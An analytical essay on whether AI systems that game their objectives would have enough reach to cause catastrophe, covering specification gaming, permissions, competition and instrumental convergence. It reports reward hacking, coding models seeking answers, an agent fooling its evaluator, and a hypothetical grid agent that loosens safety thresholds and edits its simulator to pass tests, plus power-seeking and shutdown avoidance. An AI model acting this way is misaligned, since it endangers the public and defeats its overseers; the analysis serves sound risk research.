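# World-scale affordances: would AI systems that game their objectives have the reach to cause a catastrophe?

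## How the argument gets from a gamed objective to a catastrophe

AI systems learn to pursue measurable targets, and they sometimes hit the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Engineers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. There is plenty of evidence that it happens, and it is one of the standard reasons for thinking advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But the argument also requires that a system that behaves this way will be in a position to do damage on a global scale, and there is much less agreement about that.

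The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Most people who play the game take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for completing it. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect performance in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

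The game's score is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers want. Circling the lagoon is proxy exploitation, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Designers use proxies because the real aim is often hard to write down, and this usually causes no serious trouble. The boat's software worked correctly, and the learning algorithm did its job well. The worst possible outcome was a lost game, and OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in that setting, but warned that the same kind of error can lead to dangerous actions elsewhere.

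### Four premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, laid out the case for worrying about AI systems that seek power as six numbered premises, each conditional on the ones before, so that people could argue about them separately. The argument from gamed objectives is shorter and fits into four:

1. The objectives people give AI systems are imperfect proxies for what those people want.
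2. Capable systems find the gap between proxy and purpose, and exploit it.
3. The actions open to such a system reach civilisation scale: they are enough to disable or destroy the systems on which most people's lives depend.
4. Nobody stops the harm in time.

The claim about civilisation-scale actions is the reach premise, and most of what follows concerns it.

The claims that objectives are often imperfect and that AI systems exploit the flaws are well supported. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. One robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over. Objectives learned from human judgments can be gamed too. Another agent learned to fool its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. Better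 systems can make the problem worse, Krakovna and colleagues explain, because a strong optimiser may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. A previously harmless error in the objective can then start to matter.

Language models also game their objectives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests in small text-based worlds with two scores, one visible to the agent and a hidden one that measures what the designers care about. In several of these worlds, frontier models with no training on the task got high visible scores but failed the hidden ones. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested looked for the answers to hard problems instead of working them out.

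None of this says anything about how much of the world such a system can change. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, who think the danger from highly capable systems is real, grant that most examples in the earlier literature are benign. A small piece of mathematics in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, helps to show what is missing. Write $\Pi$ for the set of courses of action open to a system, $G_S$ for the value that the specified objective puts on each course, and $G_H$ for its value by the standard people actually hold, both on a common scale. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for anything in $\Pi$. Let $\pi_S$ be the course that scores best on the specified objective and $\pi_H$ the one that is best for people. Then

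$$G_H(\pi_H) \le G_S(\pi_H)+\varepsilon \le G_S(\pi_S)+\varepsilon \le G_H(\pi_S)+2\varepsilon,$$

so a system that perfectly optimises the wrong objective costs people at most $2\varepsilon$.

The guarantee holds only for the courses of action in $\Pi$. For the boat, $\Pi$ contains only ways of steering a simulated boat, so however badly someone chose the score, the loss cannot exceed the value of a race. If $\Pi$ grows, the old $\varepsilon$ no longer applies. Designers check a proxy against the actions they have thought of, and the new actions may include some for which the score is a very poor measure of the purpose. Imperfect objectives imply that $\varepsilon$ is not zero, and exploitation implies that the system will pursue $\pi_S$, but neither determines what $\Pi$ contains.

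(The four premises are also a little compressed. A system could have enormous reach and still game its objective in some trivial way, so the full argument needs a reason to expect the exploit to run through the dangerous actions.)

### What a system can touch

The things in $\Pi$'s neighbourhood are usually called affordances. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2024) defines a system's available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has, such as internet access, a payment method or a control interface. The paper distinguishes these from absolute capabilities, which are everything the system could do given any possible affordances. A trained chatbot in cold storage, for example, keeps all its absolute capabilities but can't use them until someone loads it.

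Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and judges it by how few faults are reported each week. The company changes only what the assistant is connected to and never retrains the model.

An assistant that can only write text can still game its objective, for example by persuading a customer that a fault isn't worth reporting. This already gives it some influence on the world, as Sienicki and Sienicki note of text-only systems generally, but only through people who choose to act on what it writes.

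With an email account, the assistant can write to people who never asked it anything, for example to tell a maintenance team that a job is closed. Permissions start to matter here, because they determine which affordances a system is authorised to use, and how. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting risk through deployment context, affordances and permissions, and gives the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but may not publish any. A system with permission to publish but no connection to the site can't publish either. Our assistant might have permission to draft emails but not to send them. Security engineers would recommend this restriction under the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

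On the company's servers, the assistant can change the rule that monitoring software uses to record a fault. It may also be able to extend its own access. Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

The last setting is the control room of an electricity grid, which is part of critical infrastructure, the systems (power, water, finance, transport, communications) whose failure would endanger many people. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case very close to this. A coding agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds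 and edits the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do this, since it would struggle even to get a change to the code accepted.

This is the same mistake as in the boat example, with a different $\Pi$. The assistant's reach, meaning how much of the world its available actions can change, is greater in the control room than it was in the text box.

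Autonomy is separate from reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and distinguish it from an agent's efficacy, the complexity of its goals and its generality. Here it means how far a system acts without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates the separation by describing five levels of autonomy at which a developer could run the same agent, with the model, tools, computer and user's request held fixed. A control-room assistant that needs an engineer's approval for every command has long reach but little autonomy, while an agent that sorts holiday photographs unattended all night has a lot of autonomy but little reach. The two interact, because a person who approves every step has a chance to notice that the thresholds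 are moving, but probably won't if they approve four hundred steps an hour.

### Three disputes inside one premise

People who argue about the reach premise are often arguing about different things. Some dispute whether anyone will give AI systems dangerous reach, others whether a system could gain it without help, and others whether that reach would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Granted access is access that people or organisations deliberately give. Stix and colleagues describe a human-led route to danger, in which people connect an advanced system to high-stakes controls because they misjudge it, because they accept more risk in return for more usefulness, or because competitors are doing the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold the "normal technology" view that AI will spread and be controlled much as electricity and the internet were, expect institutions to be slower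 and more cautious about granting such access. This disagreement is mostly about how firms, regulators and armies behave, and a person could settle much of it without knowing how any AI system works.

Acquired access is access that a system obtains without anyone deciding to grant it. The idea rests on a distinction Sharkey and colleagues draw between contextual capabilities, which a system can exercise with the affordances it has now, and reachable capabilities, which include those it could exercise with affordances it could eventually obtain for itself. In their harmless example, a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find an online calculator. Finding a password on a public page would extend its capabilities in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-optimising system whose designers assumed that the routing infrastructure had no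 security holes, an assumption that a clever enough agent could exploit.

Reach is harder to separate from capability when systems can acquire access they weren't given. The two are logically independent, and Sharkey and colleagues draw them as perpendicular axes. But they add that the two may rise together among very capable systems, which are more tempting to steal and better able to copy themselves out of their developer's control. Anyone who thinks a capable optimiser will obtain reach for itself is claiming that, past some level of ability, the claim about exploitation nearly establishes the reach premise too. That is a claim about security and how such systems behave, so evidence about slow-moving hospitals or cautious electricity companies is only indirectly relevant.

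Some cases fall between access that someone decided to give and access that nobody did. If a system talks an employee into handing over a password, the employee did decide to give the access, but on false information. Each kind of access can also lead to the other, as when a system finds credentials that nobody meant to share in an email account that a manager approved. The reach premise can hold whichever kind makes the dangerous actions possible, so anyone who rejects it by pointing to limits on access has to show that those limits block both kinds and their combinations.

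A control room serves one grid, and a regional blackout, though it would kill people, falls well short of disabling the systems on which most people's lives depend. For a catastrophe, either a single AI system needs far greater reach or the reach of many systems has to add up. Carlsmith allows for the second possibility by counting the damage that power-seeking systems do "collectively", with a trillion dollars as the marker of high impact, and by asking whether such power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" to the disempowerment of humanity. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) moves further from the single-system case. It describes separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and infrastructure accidents, that make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe.

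However, the combined reach of many AI systems matters only when they fail together, or when one failure sets off the next. Ten thousand assistants that each control one building's heating have a large combined reach, but if they go wrong on different days for different reasons, the result is ten thousand separate repairs. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, linked failures would be likely if essential institutions depended on the same models, infrastructure or decision pipelines.

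### Assuming the setting or arguing for it

A threat model is a systematic account of a particular way AI might lead to catastrophe. Every threat model needs a social setting, meaning some picture of who uses AI and for what. Bales observes that the author can either assess whether this setting is plausible or simply assume it. If the setting is assumed, the threat model is conditional and concerns the risk of catastrophe if the future unfolds that way.

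Bales's argument is openly conditional. The paper assumes without argument that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent that would conquer the world to make paperclips. It also assumes that AI rapidly becomes more sophisticated and pervasive, with a central role in the economy, a larger role in military affairs, and a place in research and development. These assumptions are reasonable for Bales's purpose, which is to show that one route to disaster deserves study, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

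But a good part of the reach premise is already inside that last assumption. Write $C$ for catastrophe and $S$ for the assumed setting. Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S),$$

and a conditional threat model speaks only to $P(C \mid S)$. A reader who doubts that AI will get into the economy and the armed forces so deeply, or so soon, can accept every step Bales takes from there and come away no more worried than before.

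Other authors do argue that AI systems will be given broad reach. Stix and colleagues argue that as systems improve, the economic and strategic gains from giving them broader access will grow until restricting them becomes undesirable or too difficult. Carlsmith defends the separate premise that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy advanced systems. The argument from gamed objectives needs more than that premise, because a company can have strong incentives to deploy a system and still deny it the access it would need to cause a catastrophe.

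## The case that competition will hand AI systems dangerous reach

Denying an AI system access usually costs something. A company that lets its assistant draft emails but not send them has to pay a person to send them, and a rival that drops the rule saves those wages. People who argue that competition will give AI systems dangerous reach start from this cost and expect it to grow as the systems improve.

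### Three things a deployer controls

Stix and colleagues make the argument most fully in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, which they wrote at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. By loss of control they mean anything from severe harm that people can contain, though at great cost, to human extinction. Ideally they would have set limits based on a system's capabilities, but researchers don't agree on which capabilities are dangerous, or at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore turned to three factors outside the model: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

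The deployment context is the environment a system works in combined with the job it does there. An AI system that scans and transliterates archive documents for an army and one that forms part of a targeting system both work in a military environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time would let one failure set off others before anyone could respond. The Playbook's examples of high-stakes contexts are critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research.

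The Playbook shows how to limit affordances and permissions using the example of an assistant that summarises and replies to a person's email. The initial plan connects it to the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and authorises it to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. Internet access and permission to delete can be removed immediately, because the assistant doesn't need the internet to answer mail, and archiving messages would tidy the inbox just as well as deleting them. Other restrictions are harder. An assistant that can see every file might attach a confidential one, so the user could confine it to a single folder or approve each email before it goes out. Letting it remember only the current thread would stop it from leaking what other people wrote, but Stix and colleagues admit that this would also make it less useful.

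Their general advice is that deployers should ask whether the task needs each affordance, work out everything that affordance would make possible, and keep permissions to a minimum. Deployers should also look for failures that could spread to connected systems, and turn some deployments down. Stix and colleagues would not give any AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

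Stix and colleagues don't expect most of these limits to last. Even if deployers start out careful, they write, over time "expected economic gain will dictate" wider access. A firm or state that fears a rival will take a permanent lead also has a reason to run risks it would otherwise refuse.

All three factors can increase together. If the email assistant does well, its owner might move it from newsletters to customer contracts, connect it to the payment system, and stop checking individual messages. Each change is small and probably sensible, and no one ever decides to give an AI system control of the company's money.

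### When only a trigger is missing

Stix and colleagues call the end of this process a "state of vulnerability". In that state, a sufficiently capable AI system has or could get enough access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing.

The trigger is a malfunction, which may be either misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction. In misalignment, the system's goals depart from what people intended, and a gamed objective is one way this can happen. A pure malfunction is a fault unrelated to goals, so solving the alignment problem would not rule it out. Their example is "SolidGoldMagicarp", a string of characters so rare in older GPT models that a question about it produced an explanation of the word "distribute".

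Stix and colleagues argue that AI systems' capabilities keep improving and competition keeps widening their access, so society arrives at the state of vulnerability. It then stays safe only if every such system runs for its whole service life without a triggering fault, and nobody can prove in advance that this will happen. Each new model, setting or permission reopens the question. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that society will almost certainly face a loss-of-control threat eventually. They give no date or probability, and they accept that good safeguards could hold the danger off indefinitely.

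I​t is worth checking how much work "eventually" does here. Let $p_t$ be the chance of a catastrophe in year $t$, given that none has happened before. The chance of at least one within $T$ years is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t).$$

If $p_t$ stays at 1 percent, the cumulative risk reaches about 63 percent over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If it starts at 1 percent and better safeguards halve it every year, the total never gets much above 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. So catastrophe isn't inevitable just because the risk never reaches zero. The risk also has to fall too slowly, and the Playbook gives much less support for that claim than for the claim that the risk won't reach zero.

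The word "malfunction" raises a related problem. Some malfunction is close to certain in any complicated system, but $p_t$ counts only the faults that involve the dangerous actions. A system in a grid control room could confuse two words many times without operating a circuit breaker. Stix and colleagues also assume that such a world is unsafe because nobody can prove it safe, and they acknowledge that this applies the precautionary principle. That principle is reasonable for deciding whether to connect a system to the grid, but it isn't evidence of how likely the accident is.

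There is also no date for when AI systems would get this access. The argument is much more worrying if competition wears the limits down soon than if it takes eighty years, which would give people time to improve the safeguards.

### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, argues that competition will give AI systems dangerous reach. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to areas such as criminal justice and hospital medicine, where the tools for predicting people's outcomes still mostly use decades-old statistics. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's mid-2025 reply, argues that these are the most cautious adopters and that the most aggressive ones set the pace.

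According to the AI Futures Project, general-purpose AI fits into existing work much as a paralegal or a political staffer does, so individuals take it up without waiting for their institutions, and often against company policy. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan can simply type in the plan, whereas a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis in the 2010s had to hold meetings, sign a contract worth millions, connect the software to its own systems and train its staff.

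The group's figures are now out of date, but they show how quickly professionals took up AI. In one study, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and in a Stack Overflow survey, 62 percent of programmers used AI to help them code. Programmers have since moved on to agents that do the work themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

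But AI can be widely used without having authority. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still writes the prescription. The figure for doctors measures how many of them consult AI, so we can infer very little from it about what AI could do without them.

The AI Futures Project gives one example that complicates this distinction. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that AI might have produced the formula behind the Trump administration's tariffs, because four of the most popular models recommended the same calculation when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied it. If the story was true, a chatbot that could only give advice helped to set a large country's trade policy in a single sitting. Advice can have large effects when the person taking it is powerful. Still, people had to announce and enforce those tariffs, and everyone else could see what they were doing.

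The group's main thesis rests on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, rather than by doctors and lawyers. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and have a strong incentive to use their newest models for AI research. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and officials who rely on AI also write the rules for it. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the group's own scenario.

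Focusing on these three fixes a weakness in the general claim about bold adopters. A reckless adopter matters to the world only if it has a lot of reach or if others have to copy it. When a law firm trusts a chatbot too much, the damage is mostly limited to its own cases. An electricity grid operator often has no competitor in its territory, so a bold operator abroad puts little pressure on it. AI companies and armies, by contrast, have rivals and start with a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their evidence for slow adoption doesn't cover the area where competition may be fiercest. The AI Futures Project adds that armed forces depend on civilian AI companies, which gives governments a military reason not to restrain those companies.

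Even so, a contract doesn't show whether a model writes reports or picks targets. The Playbook's idea of deployment context is meant to capture that difference, but the group's 2025 figures aren't enough to determine which of the two a model does.

The two camps agree on more than this exchange suggests. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team joined Narayanan and Kapoor in expecting AI to spread fairly gradually until it can do virtually everything that top humans can. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as those industries become convinced that the systems are reliable. This considerably narrows the argument from the boldest adopters, because most of the dangerous handover now has to come near or after the point when AI reaches that level.

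They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons, and that nobody should give an AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it turns out to be misaligned. (The *AI 2027* side thinks a handover might make sense one day, after much more rigorous proof of safety.) The two sides disagree about whether people will withhold that power when doing so puts them at a serious disadvantage.

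### Would the limits survive?

A simple model shows how competition changes the amount of access a firm grants. Let $r$ be that amount, $B(r)$ what the firm gains from it, $L(r)$ the expected losses the firm will bear itself, and $E(r)$ the expected losses that fall on everyone else. If each extra bit of access brings a smaller gain and a larger risk, the firm stops where

$$B'(r)=L'(r),$$

while the best stopping point for society is the lower one where $B'(r)=L'(r)+E'(r)$. Competition raises $B'(r)$, because a firm that holds back also loses customers to one that doesn't. Firms therefore grant more access than they should, and the excess is worst where outsiders would suffer most of the damage. But they don't grant everything. No rival gets ahead by giving an email assistant internet access it has no use for. How large $L(r)$ is, once lawsuits and lost customers are in it, is something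 the normal technology view has a lot to say about.

Programmers make this trade-off every day, because coding agents ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver something, described reading none of the code and shipping it if it worked in testing. Yet 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never grant root access (full administrative control of the machine).

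That was self-reported, and the usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) are less reassuring. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of its permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of command-line users had written a standing rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Someone who would never knowingly hand over sensitive files may well have a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, and that program can open every file the user can unless something else confines it.

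In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans so that Claude Code no longer asks users to approve its actions. Instead, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Among business customers who adopted this mode, users delivered about 25 percent more code changes, although keener users may have been more likely to switch. At first sight this matches the Playbook's prediction, since a limit that reduced output was dropped.

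However, the old limit, human approval, was weak. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was swapped for an obviously dangerous command. They caught it 13.6 percent of the time, falling to about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more requests, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to sell, and people might be more careful with their own machines than in a test environment, but these caveats are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The new mode also ignores the broadest standing rules and blocks the agent from sending secrets to outside destinations, so for some users the agent's reach shrank even as it gained autonomy.

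Competition therefore seems likely to weaken some limits much faster than others. Some limits need a person's attention at every step, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective oversight can undermine the main selling point of agents, which is that they work on their own. A folder needs almost no further attention once someone has locked it. By this reasoning, the Playbook's advice to remove unnecessary affordances should hold up better than its suggestion that a user approve each email.

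The replacement for the human approver also matters. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that five commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control those guardrails. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains why that could be a problem. When an organisation requires two people to sign off on a sensitive action, it relies on them knowing different things and making different mistakes. Two AI agents provide a weaker check. If the checker has the same blind spot as the agent that is gaming its objective, the limit won't stop that agent even though it is still in force.

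There is also some evidence that people give AI systems less autonomy than they could. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an early 2026 study in which Anthropic described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. New users let Claude Code run a whole session without approvals only about 20 percent of the time, and more experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted more when something looked unusual. This looks more like trust growing with experience than a race to hand over everything at once, though the trend is still towards more autonomy.

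All of this evidence comes from software, where the person who loosens a limit benefits within hours and can often undo a bad change. A grid operator has less to gain from speed and can't reverse a blackout. An army can't reverse a strike either, but it has a rival, and it may loosen its limits if it believes the rival already has.

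## The case that a capable optimiser will obtain reach for itself

Even if every firm and army kept its limits on AI systems' access in place, some researchers would still expect a sufficiently capable system to gain dangerous reach. Such limits keep the system from a higher score, and strong optimisers are good at getting past obstacles. In some cases, AI agents have already obtained access that nobody gave them, but the argument predates those cases and doesn't depend on them.

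### Resources serve almost any goal

The original argument is that a system with nearly any goal has a motive to acquire money, computing power and influence, because they help with nearly any project. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, listed resource acquisition as one of four "natural drives" of self-improving systems, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals.

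Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if getting the resources has no downside and the agent has no better option, it never has a reason to stop. Carlsmith uses the same idea to argue that misaligned systems would seek power over people.

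Bostrom accepts that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or that face rivals of similar power. An AI office assistant on a well-defended network is in roughly that position. Stealing a password takes effort and risks getting the assistant switched off, so the theft is worthwhile only if the extra access would raise its score by more than the effort and the risk of shutdown would lower it.

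Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual argument moves from the claim that power is useful to many agents to the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Agents may not pursue power even if it would be useful to them, or may pursue some without going that far. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other things matter too. Most of the support for instrumental convergence concerns the first claim, but the argument for catastrophe needs the second.

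Thorstad also doubts that capable systems would misread their instructions so badly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and the model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what an agent does when a score is at stake. The coding models that Gui tested looked for the answers even though most of them could presumably explain why that is cheating.

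Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, the best policy keeps options open and so tends to avoid shutdown, which is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment, Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. A clever agent would presumably see that these states are much alike, but then the number of states is not good evidence of what it would do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives an agent randomly chosen desires and finds some biases. These include biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they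 are, but neither is a tendency to take over something like a power grid.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But the claim may not help much with prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is more predictive for agents with "a good shot at attaining absolute or near-absolute power". That is a problem for anyone using the claim to establish the reach premise, because the argument works best for a system that already has a good chance of gaining enormous reach.

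### Optimising an arbitrary goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent about what people want before it was safe to let the agent optimise at full strength. Their argument doesn't assume that the agent seeks power.

In their model, the agent chooses a policy $\pi$ from a set $\Pi$, and the environment turns that policy into an outcome. An outcome is a whole future history, which for a coding agent includes every prompt, log entry and test result. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a value between $-1$ and $1$ according to how much the designer likes it. The agent doesn't know $r^*$. It has a proxy reward $\hat r$, which the designer fixes in advance, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward in the actual environment.

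Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist because they depend only on outcomes. When a developer trains a system to imitate people, the objective instead evaluates the system's actions. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. But a designer who doesn't know how to do it can't check the agent's method in advance.

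The agent in this model is capable because it knows its environment. If $\Pi$ contains everything the agent could physically do, including things nobody authorised, this knowledge can also give it reach. Suppose some sequence of keystrokes would open the control room. An agent that knows the environment knows that sequence, so a permission protects the control room only if it blocks those keystrokes. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss permissions, but this is how their model connects to acquired access.

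Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The first, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a robot run by a randomly initialised neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. They call $V_0$ the contemporary value because they think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent.

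The other value, $\overline V$, is called the primordial value and comes from an agent that knows the environment thoroughly but optimises an arbitrary reward. If the reward is a randomly initialised network that scores camera images, a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world until the images scored well, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. $\overline V$ is the true reward the designer can expect from the best such arbitrary objective.

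The safety threshold $V^\dagger$ lies between them:

$$\overline V+\tfrac{1}{2}\overline\sigma \;\le\; V^\dagger \;\le\; V_0,$$

where $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues that arbitrary objective. An expected value below $V^\dagger$ counts as catastrophic. A malicious agent that set out to minimise $r^*$ could do much worse than $\overline V$, but malice isn't what worries Marklund and colleagues.

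### The price of a safe objective

Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain, measured in bits by the mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$. If the agent builds its proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, the message must be at least that many bits long.

Write $b$ for the baseline term $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$. If an agent that fully optimises the proxy achieves at least $V^\dagger$, and two independence assumptions hold, then

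$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(V^\dagger\,\|\,b),\qquad D(v\,\|\,b)=v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}.$$

The divergence factor $D$ compares two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities $v$ and $b$. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. In the theorem, it reflects how much information the designer needs to supply to raise the result from the level an arbitrary goal would give up to the safety threshold.

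The other factor, $1/p$, depends on how attainable outcomes are. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. The quantity $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, so $1/p$ is large when even that outcome is unlikely to be achieved.

A simplified version of the problem shows why attainability multiplies the number of bits the designer needs. Suppose outcomes are sorted at random into a thousand groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, so each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The designer has to fix the proxy before learning which group it is, and the agent will then pursue the highest-scoring outcome in that group. The proxy must therefore score a good outcome highest in every group, which takes an average of at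 least $D$ bits per group. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan.

Some illustrative numbers help. Let the threshold be 0.5 and the baseline term 0.01, so that an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave almost nothing the designer values. Then

$$D=0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.3\text{ bits}.$$

With a baseline of 0.45, where an arbitrary goal does nearly as well as the threshold requires, $D$ is about 0.007 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the attainability factor for a coding agent might be in the millions or billions. If it is a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits (290 megabytes) with the low baseline and about 7 million bits (0.9 megabytes) with the high one.

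Although 290 megabytes is a lot of information about anybody's preferences, it isn't an astronomical amount. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, then multiplying by the millions or billions of outcomes in the contingency plan. With a threshold of 0.5, though, $D$ reaches one terabyte only if the baseline is around $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. A baseline that small is more plausible than it sounds, because most conceivable strings of log entries are noise and don't describe a working computer system. The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as a possible outcome.

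The theorem is still stronger than a proof that dangerous proxies exist, because Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to every proxy that contains too little information, including the ones a sensible designer would choose. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) contains a proof of the weaker kind, which shows that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. The proxy in that proof isn't a natural one, and the result doesn't indicate how often training would produce anything like it.

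### Where reach comes in

Marklund and colleagues limit how hard an agent optimises and don't discuss access rights, so applying their theorem to reach takes some inference. Suppose none of the policies in $\Pi$ can do much damage, as with the boat in the lagoon. An agent that pursues an arbitrary goal will then leave the world roughly as it found it, and $\overline V$ will be close to $V_0$. When the gap between them closes, no safety threshold can fit there and the theorem predicts no catastrophe.

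Narrower reach can also raise the bound. Removing policies leaves the agent fewer ways to bring about any given outcome, so $p$ cannot rise and $1/p$ cannot fall. In the example, raising the baseline from 0.01 to 0.45 cut $D$ by a factor of about 320. If the restrictions that raised the baseline also made the most attainable outcome 320 times harder to attain, the minimum number of bits would be unchanged.

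That wouldn't make the restricted system as dangerous as the unrestricted one, because the bound measures how hard it is to write an objective that clears the threshold, not how much damage results from failing to clear it. With a baseline of 0.45 and little variation, even an arbitrary goal would give the designer about 0.45, only slightly below the threshold, whereas the designer would lose nearly everything if the baseline were 0.01.

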